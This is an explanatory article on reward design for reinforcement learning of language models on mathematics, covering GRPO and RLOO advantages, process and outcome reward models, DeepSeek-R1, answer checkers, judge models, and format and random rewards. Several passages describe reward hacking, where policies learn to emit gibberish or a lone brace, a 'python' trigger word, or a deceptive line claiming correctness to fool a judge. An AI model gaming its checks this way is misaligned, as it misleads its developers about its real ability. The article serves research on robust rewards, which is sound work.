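# Reward design for training language models on mathematics: answer rewards, process rewards, partial credit and penalties

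## What a reward does when a language model is trained on mathematics

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one. Developers first train the model to predict ordinary text and then, usually, to imitate worked solutions. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems itself. Reward design means choosing the formula that turns each attempt into a number, called the reward. A training program then adjusts the model to make attempts with high rewards more likely.

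Mathematics suits this kind of training because many problems have a final answer that a program can check. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, contrast this approach, which produced the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with training on human preferences, where a second model must first learn from people's comparisons which replies they prefer. But a correct answer is weak evidence of a good solution. Checking only the final answer doesn't show which earlier step went wrong, or whether two errors cancelled out. Designers therefore add other components to the reward, such as scores for individual steps or penalties for length. Each addition also gives the model another way to score well without getting better at mathematics, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

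### Eight attempts at one problem

The model being trained is called the policy, and each complete solution it writes during training is a rollout. A program compares each rollout's final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is the answer reward, which papers also call a success, outcome or verifiable reward. Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for one problem, and three of the final answers match.

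A reward of 1 doesn't show whether a rollout did better than usual, since the policy may solve that problem nearly every time. The training program therefore subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the policy's usual score on the problem, from each reward. The result is called the advantage. The simplest baseline is the group's average reward, here 3/8 or 0.375. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625, and each wrong one has 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. If seven of the eight had been correct, each success would have had an advantage of +0.125 and the one failure −0.875, which is seven times as large in magnitude.

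The program updates the model's parameters to make each token in a rollout more likely at the point where it occurred if the rollout's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The size of the change is proportional to the advantage. The program then repeats this many times on other problems, each time with fresh rollouts from the slightly altered policy.

Three algorithms recur in this work. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction from its value at sampling time, the formula gives no further benefit for moving it in the same direction. PPO normally takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the reward from a half-written solution. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) notes that PPO can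 require four models in memory at once. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the limit on updates but drops the value model. It uses the group's average reward as the baseline and divides each reward's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an older method that Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models, compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

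For the group with three correct rollouts the numbers come out as follows.

| Method | Baseline | Advantage, correct rollout | Advantage, wrong rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group average only | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| RLOO | 2/7 for a correct rollout, 3/7 for a wrong one | +0.714 | −0.429 |
| GRPO | 0.375, then division by 0.484 | +1.291 | −0.775 |

The first two rows differ only by a constant factor (the plain figure is 7/8 of the RLOO figure), so adjusting the learning rate can cancel the difference. But the division in GRPO shifts weight toward problems the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails, as Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, it raised these problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

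Now suppose all eight rollouts are wrong. The average is 0, every advantage is 0 − 0, and no token moves. If all eight are right, every advantage is 1 − 1 and again nothing happens. Bay and Yearick make this exact for GRPO. With *k* correct rollouts in a group of *G*, the update is the contrast between the average correct and the average wrong rollout, multiplied by

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The multiplier is 0.48 for three out of eight, close to its maximum of 0.5 at four out of eight. It is 0.33 for one out of eight, and zero for none or all eight.

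Unanimous groups, which give no training signal, are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of *G* rollouts is unanimous with probability *p*<sup>G</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>G</sup>. With groups of eight, that is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups across Big-Math at 44%. Larger groups help but take more compute. To get 95% of the signal that an unlimited group would give, a problem solved half the time needs 11 rollouts, and one solved one time in twenty needs 69.

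Some recipes discard the unanimous groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for instance, keeps a group only if it contains at least one right and one wrong rollout. This makes each batch more useful, but it doesn't help with problems the policy cannot yet solve. Those problems are much of the practical reason to score something besides the answer. Eight wrong solutions can be wrong to different degrees, and a reward that scores them differently gives the training program something to compare.

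### Steps, returns and credit

Even in a mixed group, the answer reward doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a rollout. Every token of a correct rollout receives +0.625, including the tokens of a wrong turn that the policy later abandoned, and every token of a failed rollout receives −0.375, including those in nine sound lines before the mistake. Over enough rollouts this partly averages out, because bad steps appear more often in failures than in successes, but finding them this way is slow. Working out how much each part of a solution contributed to the result is the problem of credit assignment.

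Step rewards are an attempt to speed it up. A step is a segment of the solution, usually a line or a paragraph, with a score of its own. What the training program credits to a step is its return, which is normally its own reward plus all the rewards that come after it:

$$R_k=\sum_{j=k}^{K} r_j$$

where *K* is the number of steps. Earlier rewards drop out because a step cannot influence what came before it. With an answer reward alone, the only nonzero term sits at the very end, so in a correct solution every step has a return of 1. With step scores of, say, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, the returns are 2.0, 1.1, 0.3 and 0.2.

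Those returns are all positive, and the first step's return is high partly because so many steps follow it. A policy can exploit such a sum by padding its solutions with extra steps. The step-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* first subtracts the average of all step scores in the group and divides by their standard deviation, then adds up the results from each step onward. If the group average in the example is 0.5, and we skip the division for simplicity, the centred scores are 0.4, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.3, and the sums are 0, −0.4, −0.7 and −0.3. The third step, which has the lowest score, is now discouraged most, as it should be. But the second step is also discouraged, despite its score of 0.8, because of the low scores that follow it. Credit assignment therefore depends as much on the rule for combining step scores as on scoring the steps separately.

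Most of the designs in use are variations on one objective, which the policy's parameters *θ* should make as large as possible:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[w_a\,r_{\text{answer}}(x,y)+w_s\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{\text{step}}(x,y_{\le k})\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *x* is a problem, *y* a rollout, and *y*<sub>≤k</sub> its first *k* steps. 𝔼 averages over problems and over the policy's own rollouts. The weights *w*<sub>a</sub> and *w*<sub>s</sub> set how much the answer and the steps each contribute, and when *w*<sub>s</sub> is zero, training rewards only the answer.

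The last term is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy π<sub>θ</sub> from drifting away from a reference copy π<sub>ref</sub>, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. It is the average, over the policy's rollouts, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign to each rollout. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. Ahmadian and colleagues consider the penalty crucial when the reward comes from a learned model, since without it the policy's text loses coherence. The penalty has become less common in training on mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many reasoning recipes now switch it off, and *Reasoning Curriculum* leaves it out to encourage exploration. This may be partly because strange text is less likely to earn a high reward from an exact answer check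 than from a learned reward model.

### Where the scores come from

The answer reward needs only a known answer and a program that compares the model's answer with it. On GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, every answer is a whole number, so the program can match strings. On other problems, it may have to recognise that two algebraic expressions are equal.

An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained to read a problem and a solution and predict how likely the final answer is to be right. Its training data is easy to produce because developers can sample solutions to problems with known answers and label each one by whether its final answer is right. The model can then score solutions to problems without known answers.

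A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main uses for PRMs, which are supplying rewards during training and guiding the search for a good solution after training, often by choosing among several candidates. A PRM's score, like an ORM's, is a prediction. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to PRMs for this reason, arguing that a learned judge of steps reintroduces the risk of gaming that exact answer checks had removed.

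Labels for a PRM are harder to get than those for an ORM, because no simple program can tell whether a step in a solution is sound. One way to get them is to ask people. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. The researchers removed about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous, which left 1,560 labelled solutions. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a much larger public set of 800,000 human labels that mark each step as good, neutral or bad. Using their PRM to choose among sampled solutions gave correct answers to 78% of a representative subset of MATH, a collection of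 competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K.

The other way to label a step is to sample continuations from it. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) cuts the solution off after the step, has a language model (the completer) write several endings, and counts how many reach the known answer. If three of eight endings reach it, the soft label is 3/8 and the hard label is 1, because the hard label requires only one success. With eight endings per step, this method labelled about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and about 270,000 for MATH without human annotators.

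A soft label of 3/8, like the average of 3/8 in the group of eight rollouts above, estimates a chance of success. The group average estimates it from the bare problem, and the soft label estimates it from a partial solution. The label therefore measures how likely a particular completer is to reach the correct answer from that point, rather than whether the step is true. A strong completer may ignore or repair a false step, giving it a high label, while a weak one may fail after a sound step that begins a difficult approach.

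Wang and colleagues marked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels, made using four endings and a completer with 70 billion parameters, agreed with their marks 86% of the time. More endings made the hard labels worse, as one would expect if each extra ending gives a bad step another chance to reach the right answer by luck. Larger completers produced better labels. The sample was small and covered only school arithmetic. Agreement could well be lower on harder problems, where completers fail more often for reasons unrelated to the step.

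### The 2022 comparison of process and outcome

Uesato and colleagues ran the first full comparison of feedback on final answers and feedback on reasoning steps in a language task. They used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, and people still cite the experiment in support of each kind of feedback.

The outcome arm started from a model given only five worked examples in its prompt. In repeated rounds, the model generated 96 solutions to each training problem and was trained on those with the correct final answer. The process arm trained a model to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. At test time, each model took a majority vote over 96 solutions. The final answer was wrong on 23.5% of problems in the outcome arm and 22.3% in the process arm. These error rates are similar, although the outcome arm needed only a few tokens of supervision per problem and the process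 arm needed hundreds.

When the final answer was correct, human raters still found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the outcome arm's solutions, against 11.4% of the process arm's. In one example, the model was asked how many face masks someone uses in two days and reached the correct answer, 12, by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day".

These reasoning figures are noisy. They rest on 200 problems per model, and they depend heavily on how faults were counted. The outcome arm's rate is 7.9% if both raters had to see a fault and 31.7% if one was enough, and the process arm's is 4.8% or 18.0%. Treating the figures as a comparison of rewards is also a problem, because the process arm received no reward and was instead trained to copy good solutions.

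A later part of the same study is a closer test, because the reward during training came from a learned model. When the model that had imitated human solutions was trained against an ORM, it ended with 12.7% answer errors and 3.4% reasoning errors. Trained against a PRM, it ended with 12.9% and 3.8%, so step labels gave no benefit in this test. A likely explanation is that the ORM had learned to do much of what a PRM does without being trained on step labels. Its step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer itself. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a bad step seldom leads to a right answer.

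### Choosing among solutions and training on the scores

When a PRM chooses among finished solutions by ranking them, it does not influence the policy that writes them, so a ranking mistake affects only one problem. The solutions also tend to resemble the text the PRM was trained on.

Training removes both protections. The policy changes in response to the scores, so if the PRM overrates some turn of phrase, rollouts that contain it get positive advantages and the phrase becomes more common in the next round. The PRM can be right about nearly every solution the original policy would have written and still be a poor reward, because training shifts the policy toward the solutions the PRM overrates. *VeriGate* (2026) describes this exploitation of systematic flaws as the main objection to using PRM scores as the primary reward. Real improvement in the policy also causes trouble, since it too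 produces solutions unlike those the PRM learned from. *DeepSeekMath* allows for this by retraining the reward model as the policy changes, on fresh rollouts mixed with 10% of older data.

*Math-Shepherd* reports figures for both uses. PPO with its PRM as the reward raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The same training with an ORM reached 81.8% and 31.3%. So a PRM can work as a training reward, and here it beat the ORM by about two points. Wang and colleagues did not run PPO with an exact answer check, which would have been the most useful comparison.

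Wang and colleagues tested the PRM as a selector before and after PPO, having it choose among 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Before PPO, the PRM got 37.3% right and a plain majority vote got 35.1%. After PPO, the PRM got 41.1% and the vote got 42.3%. On the easier GSM8K, the PRM kept a one-point lead. They attribute the reversal on MATH to the reward model being too weak for the stronger policy.

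Using a reward model to select among candidate answers has a mild form of the same weakness. In their experiments, 70-billion-parameter reward models chose better as the number of candidates grew, while 7-billion-parameter ones chose worse. With more candidates, there is a greater chance that the reward model gives a bad one a high score. Training is in effect a much longer search of this kind, in which the language model also learns from the high-scoring answers it finds.

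Language models have become much better at mathematics since these experiments. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) described a score of 83.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest in which every answer is a whole number, as impressive. As of December 2026, the strongest models have largely saturated contests of that sort. The problem for their developers is now silent groups in which every rollout is correct, rather than every one wrong. If a policy gets a problem right 99% of the time, all the rollouts will be correct in 92% of groups of eight, and the answer reward provides no learning signal from those groups.

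Most public controlled comparisons of rewards use much smaller open models, presumably because each reward needs its own training run. For example, *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (October 2026) compares three ways of making step labels by training the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each. One of the three still samples eight continuations per step. Small models fail often enough on standard problems for differences between rewards to show. These comparisons cannot show whether the same differences would appear in a model that rarely fails those problems.

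## DeepSeek-R1: rewarding the right answer in the right format

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, and described their training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a version of which later appeared in *Nature*. Much of the later work on rewards for mathematics copies this design or argues with it. R1-Zero's reward has two parts with equal weight:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

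The answer part is 1 if the final answer, which the model must put in a box, matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The format part rewards the model for writing its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag. Neither part depends on the content of the reasoning. The mathematical training set had 26,000 problems, from regional contests to international Olympiads, whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

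DeepSeek trained with GRPO, so only differences within a group of rollouts matter. Once every rollout uses the tags, the format reward raises each score and the group's average by the same amount, so it cancels. It affects training only while some rollouts use the tags and others don't. During that period, weighting the two rewards equally can cancel out the reward for a correct answer. If the format reward is also worth 1, and one rollout in a group of eight reaches the right answer but omits the tags while the other seven use the tags but get the problem wrong, all eight score 1. Every advantage is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from the correct answer.

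R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model to imitate a few thousand readable solutions and then ran reinforcement learning with a third term, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

DeepSeek tested this term on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning when trained without the term, but not when trained with it. The term left mathematics scores about the same and lowered programming scores slightly. DeepSeek kept it anyway because people prefer readable output.

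A language term like this can affect training more than its size suggests. Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, seven are entirely in English, and the eighth has 5% of its words in Chinese. The rewards differ by only 0.05, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also small. The eighth rollout's advantage is −2.65, exactly what it would be if that rollout had been the only wrong answer in the group. The language term has little effect when a group mixes right and wrong answers, because the answer rewards then account for most of the standard deviation, but it supplies the whole training signal when the answers are all right or all wrong.

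### What the two models learned

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained to imitate worked solutions. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. The coefficient on the KL penalty was 0.001, one fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the policy drifted but set no fixed limit on its total drift from the base model.

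Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 64 solutions reached 86.7%. On the hardest of MATH's five levels, accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%. The reward had no term for length or method, yet solutions grew longer throughout training. The number of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold, though longer solutions would contain more of them anyway. "Wait" became frequent only after about step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and solution length jumped.

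R1 initially lost some of this accuracy in exchange for readability. After imitating the readable solutions, the model scored 59.0% on the same examination. The first stage of reinforcement learning raised its score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%. It also solved 75% of the 2025 examination, whose problems appeared after its training, so memorised contest problems cannot account for most of its ability.

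The same training method helped small models much less. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the examination, and the models' output became repetitive as it grew longer. A later run with Qwen2-Math-7B, one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, did better, reaching 22.3% on the 2024 examination, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions.

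### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the project and gives three reasons for abandoning them. The first is that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. In a short solution to a school problem, each line is a natural step. R1-Zero writes solutions thousands of tokens long and revises earlier claims as it goes, so it may be about to correct a false line. DeepSeek makes a similar point about the value model in PPO, which must predict the final reward from a partial solution that the model may later contradict.

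DeepSeek's second reason is that nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale. Human labels can also be wrong, as about 20% of those in PRM800K are, according to an estimate cited in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards.

Finally, DeepSeek argues that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes compute and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek had seen hacking with another learned reward, a model that scored replies for helpfulness. As training went on, the reward rose while performance in programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last stage. Studies of PRMs have found similar failures. In one, reported by Gupta and Joshi, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters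 fell from 71% to 31% on GSM8K after training on a PRM's scores. In another, 43% of the policy's gain in reward came from wording, since it vanished when the researchers rephrased the solutions.

DeepSeek gives no figures for its own PRM experiments and says its failures don't show that the method can't work. It also grants that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search. The word "inevitably" goes further than the evidence, since *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM improved a policy more than an ORM did, though with a far smaller model than R1. The argument that a PRM takes extra resources is harder to dismiss. For a company that already has tens of thousands of problems with known answers, a PRM has to work better than an answer check that takes almost no compute and is much harder to fool.

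### How a program marks an answer

An answer checker first extracts the answer, usually by looking for the box or for tags around the final line. It then normalises the text by removing spaces, units and typesetting commands that don't change the meaning. Finally, it compares the result with the reference. If the two strings differ, better checkers pass both to a computer algebra program such as SymPy, which tests whether one expression minus the other simplifies to zero. An answer of 0.5 then matches a reference of 1/2, and (*x* + 1)² matches *x*² + 2*x* + 1.

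Each stage can fail. Gupta and Joshi report that changing only how the answer is extracted can move a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a strict script that rejected "f(x) = 2x" because the model had put it in a box, and rejected a correct list of four number pairs because each pair had its own box. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found that SymPy-based comparison rejected −4*in* when the reference was −4*ni*, with the *i* typeset differently. It also rejected an infinite product because its running index was *m* instead of *n*.

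Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often rule-based checkers misjudge answers. They collected 8,000 solutions to problems from four training sets and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each final answer as right or wrong, after confirming that its labels agreed closely with people's. They then tested three widely used checkers on the solutions from the strongest model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on the most difficult training set. They also did worse on answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are more complicated to write down.

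Gupta and Joshi cite two other audits that found correct answers being rejected. In one, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. In the other, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. Rule-based checkers seldom accept wrong answers, but one accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, as a tolerance of one part in 10,000 would allow.

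How much damage such errors do depends on whether the policy can influence them. Suppose first that they strike at random. If a checker accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, a wrong answer earns *a* on average and a right one earns 1 − *b*. The baseline removes whatever the two have in common, so what remains to learn from is the gap:

$$J = (1-b)-a = 1-a-b$$

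Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives *J* = 0.90. A language model acting as the checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives *J* = 0.50. If its errors were purely random, the second checker would roughly halve the speed of learning. Some policies can tolerate many incorrect rewards. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, a similar-sized model from Meta, collapsed when 30% were reversed.

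Errors that follow a pattern are different, because the policy can learn the pattern. In a controlled test in the same review, a policy trained with a checker that wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python" ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The policy did not learn to use a trigger word that worked only half the time. Wrong rejections that follow a pattern do less harm if the policy can write its answer another way. For example, a policy whose checker rejects fractions and accepts decimals will learn to write decimals. The answer reward therefore also rewards format, even if the designer adds no separate format reward.

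### Language models as checkers

An obvious way to reduce false rejections is to have a language model recheck every answer that the rules reject. Huang and colleagues did this with a small judge model of 1.5 billion parameters. In a test on fixed solutions, about three in ten of the rejected answers that the judge accepted were actually wrong. Even so, a Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with the judge averaged 57.3% over six mathematical benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone, though training took 25.7% longer.

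They then trained the judge further by rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own correct verdicts. The judge became better at recognising right answers and rejecting wrong ones in a fixed set of solutions, but it failed in reinforcement learning. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply while the policy's accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long run of gibberish, which the judge accepted. A judge's accuracy on fixed solutions is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward, for the same reason that a PRM's ranking ability is a poor guide.

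The original, less accurate judge also accepted meaningless symbols 23.6% of the time when the researchers tried them, but the policy never learned to use them during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that a stronger policy would have. A judge that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning was much more robust, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. They attribute the difference to written reasoning, which the text under review can steer.

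Gupta and Joshi describe the answer reward as the basis of most open reasoning models in 2026. Aggarwal and colleagues, most of them at Meta, keep the all-or-nothing reward but replace the rules with a large judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They wanted to train on problems whose answers are matrices, inequalities or piecewise functions, which rules handle badly. They also used GPT-OSS-120B to produce the reference answers for these 249,000 problems, sampling eight solutions to each and keeping the answer if at least five agreed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each of three checkers, on these problems and on DeepScaleR, a set of contest problems with mostly short answers. The figures are average scores across eight benchmarks.

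| Checker | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on complex answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 13.31 | 13.31 |
| Rules (math-verify) | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| Small judge (general-verifier, 1.5 billion parameters) | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| Large judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of checker hardly matters when answers are short, but it determines whether the policy learns anything when they are complicated. The small judge left the policy worse than before training, although its verdicts had matched people's on 83% of a set of disputed answers. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect checker can ruin a run, but the kind of imperfection probably matters more than the amount. Huang and colleagues attacked the same small judge and found two weaknesses that a policy could learn to exploit. It accepted wrong answers 22% of the time if they opened with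 a deceptive line, such as a claim to know that the answer was correct, and it accepted gibberish 18% of the time.

Even a large judge can make mistakes, as *Hybrid Reinforcement* found when OpenAI's o3 gave full credit for sets of solutions that were only partly correct. But this is a smaller fault than accepting an opening brace. DeepSeek also regards a language model that compares short answers with a reference as a robust reward. Aggarwal and colleagues worked with policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show how well such a judge would withstand a much stronger policy.

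### What the format reward teaches

A separate format reward may be unnecessary if the checker already gives no reward when it cannot find an answer. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) dropped the format reward and gave 1 if the text between the answer tags matched the reference and 0 otherwise, including when a tag was missing. The base model often used the required format from the start and learned to use it routinely early in training. In preliminary experiments, more complicated rewards brought no benefit and left more room for reward hacking.

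A strict format rule can also do harm. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families with a reward for the answer alone. It warns that format rules can hinder exploration and lower final performance, particularly in base models that struggle with the format at first. Suppose a weak model solves a problem one time in ten and, independently, boxes its answer one time in five. If only boxed answers count, 2% of its rollouts are rewarded and most of its right answers count as failures. The share of groups of eight rollouts with no reward is then 85%, compared with 43% if any right answer counts. For such models, it is better to accept a right answer wherever it appears. *SimpleRL-Zoo* asks only models that follow instructions well to box their answers.

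Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, went to the other extreme and removed the answers. Their format-only reward is 1 if the solution follows the expected layout and its final answer parses as mathematics, whether or not that answer is right. A second version adds a reward for moderate length. With *x* as the solution's length divided by the maximum, and *p* = 0.5,

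$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & 0\le x\le p\\[2ex] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & p<x\le 1\end{cases}$$

The length score rises from 0 to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. A badly formatted solution can never score above zero, whatever its length. The maximum was 3,072 tokens, so any well-formatted solution of 1,536 tokens gets the full score, even if every line is false.

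Xin and colleagues trained several models with these rewards and with an ordinary answer reward, using GRPO and the DeepScaleR problems. The table gives the average accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and a second contest set.

| Starting model | Before training | Answer reward | Format only | Format and length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
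| OctoThinker-8B (from Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| Mathstral-7B (from Mistral) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding format alone produced 91% of the improvement that the answer reward produced. The two runs were indistinguishable for the first 15 steps, which supplied about 85% of the total gain, and then the format-only run went flat. The share was 59% for the Llama model and 44% for the Mistral model. DeepSeek-Math-7B is the clearest case of a model held back by presentation. It was built for mathematics but scored 0.3%, so it was surely failing at something other than mathematics, and the format reward fixed as much of the problem as the answer reward did.

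Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly brings out knowledge the model already has. They point out that Qwen2.5-Math often solves a problem at least once in 64 attempts but is much less reliable on a single attempt. In their main comparison, the format-and-length reward reaches more than 90% of the answer reward's final score on every model. This overstates the method's effect, since the final score includes what the model could do before training. As a share of the answer reward's improvement, the figure is 85% for the Llama model and 78% for the largest Qwen model. The format-and-length reward's apparent lead over the answer reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also uncertain. AIME has 30 problems and each model had one attempt at each, so a difference of two problems accounts for more than half of the lead.

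### Rewards from coin tosses

In one experiment, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which did not depend even on format. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. By the formula above, the policy should have learned nothing from the random rewards, because a coin toss accepts half the wrong answers and rejects half the right ones, which makes *J* zero.

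One explanation is the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far each update moves a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, to 1, so the limit only restricts how far it can fall, to 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.1 is restricted in both directions, to between 0.08 and 0.12. Over many random rewards, common tokens gain on rare ones, and the policy writes more of what it already tended to write. Accuracy goes up if the policy's usual approach to a problem is better than its occasional departures from it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a related account, in which random rewards with this limit mainly change the policy's entropy, meaning how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens.

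But the limit can't explain the format results, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B still averaged 55.0% with the format-and-length reward when Xin and colleagues switched the limit off. Another suspicion is that Qwen models saw test problems, or close relatives of them, before reinforcement learning began, and that almost any further training helps them recall the answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that Qwen2.5-Math's own technical report acknowledges possible contamination from MATH. Xin and colleagues still found considerable gains when they tested their method on problems published after the Qwen2.5 models, so recall can explain at most part of their results.

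*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested the effect of the prompt by training OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with random rewards on strings of random tokens. In one condition, an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string, and in the other the string stood alone. After 500 steps, the models trained with and without the instruction differed sharply in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The instruction apparently triggers mathematical habits that some of the random updates then reinforce. How much a model changes also depends on its earlier training, since two versions of OLMo-2 responded differently to identical rollouts and rewards.

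A rise in one model's score is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. A new reward that lifts Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 20 points on MATH-500 has done no better than a random reward. A more informative experiment would also train the same model with an ordinary answer reward and, ideally, with a random or format-only one, then repeat the comparison on another model family. The same doubt applies to R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it says that base models have substantial untapped potential for reasoning. Without a format-only or random-reward run on that base model, nobody can say how much of the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% was new ability.

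Correct answers still matter. The format-only run stalled within 15 steps, while R1-Zero was still improving after 8,000. In the experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, which also used a Qwen model, the same policy finished at 9.54, 16.30 or 31.80 on problems with complicated answers, depending only on how well the checker distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

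## Penalties for length, repetition and admitted shortcuts

R1-Zero's accuracy rose as its solutions grew longer, but growth in length can also make training fail. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate long solutions by Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained them with PPO and a plain answer reward. Both models' solutions grew until many hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens. A solution cut off there usually has no final answer and gets no reward, so accuracy fell, at some points to nearly zero.

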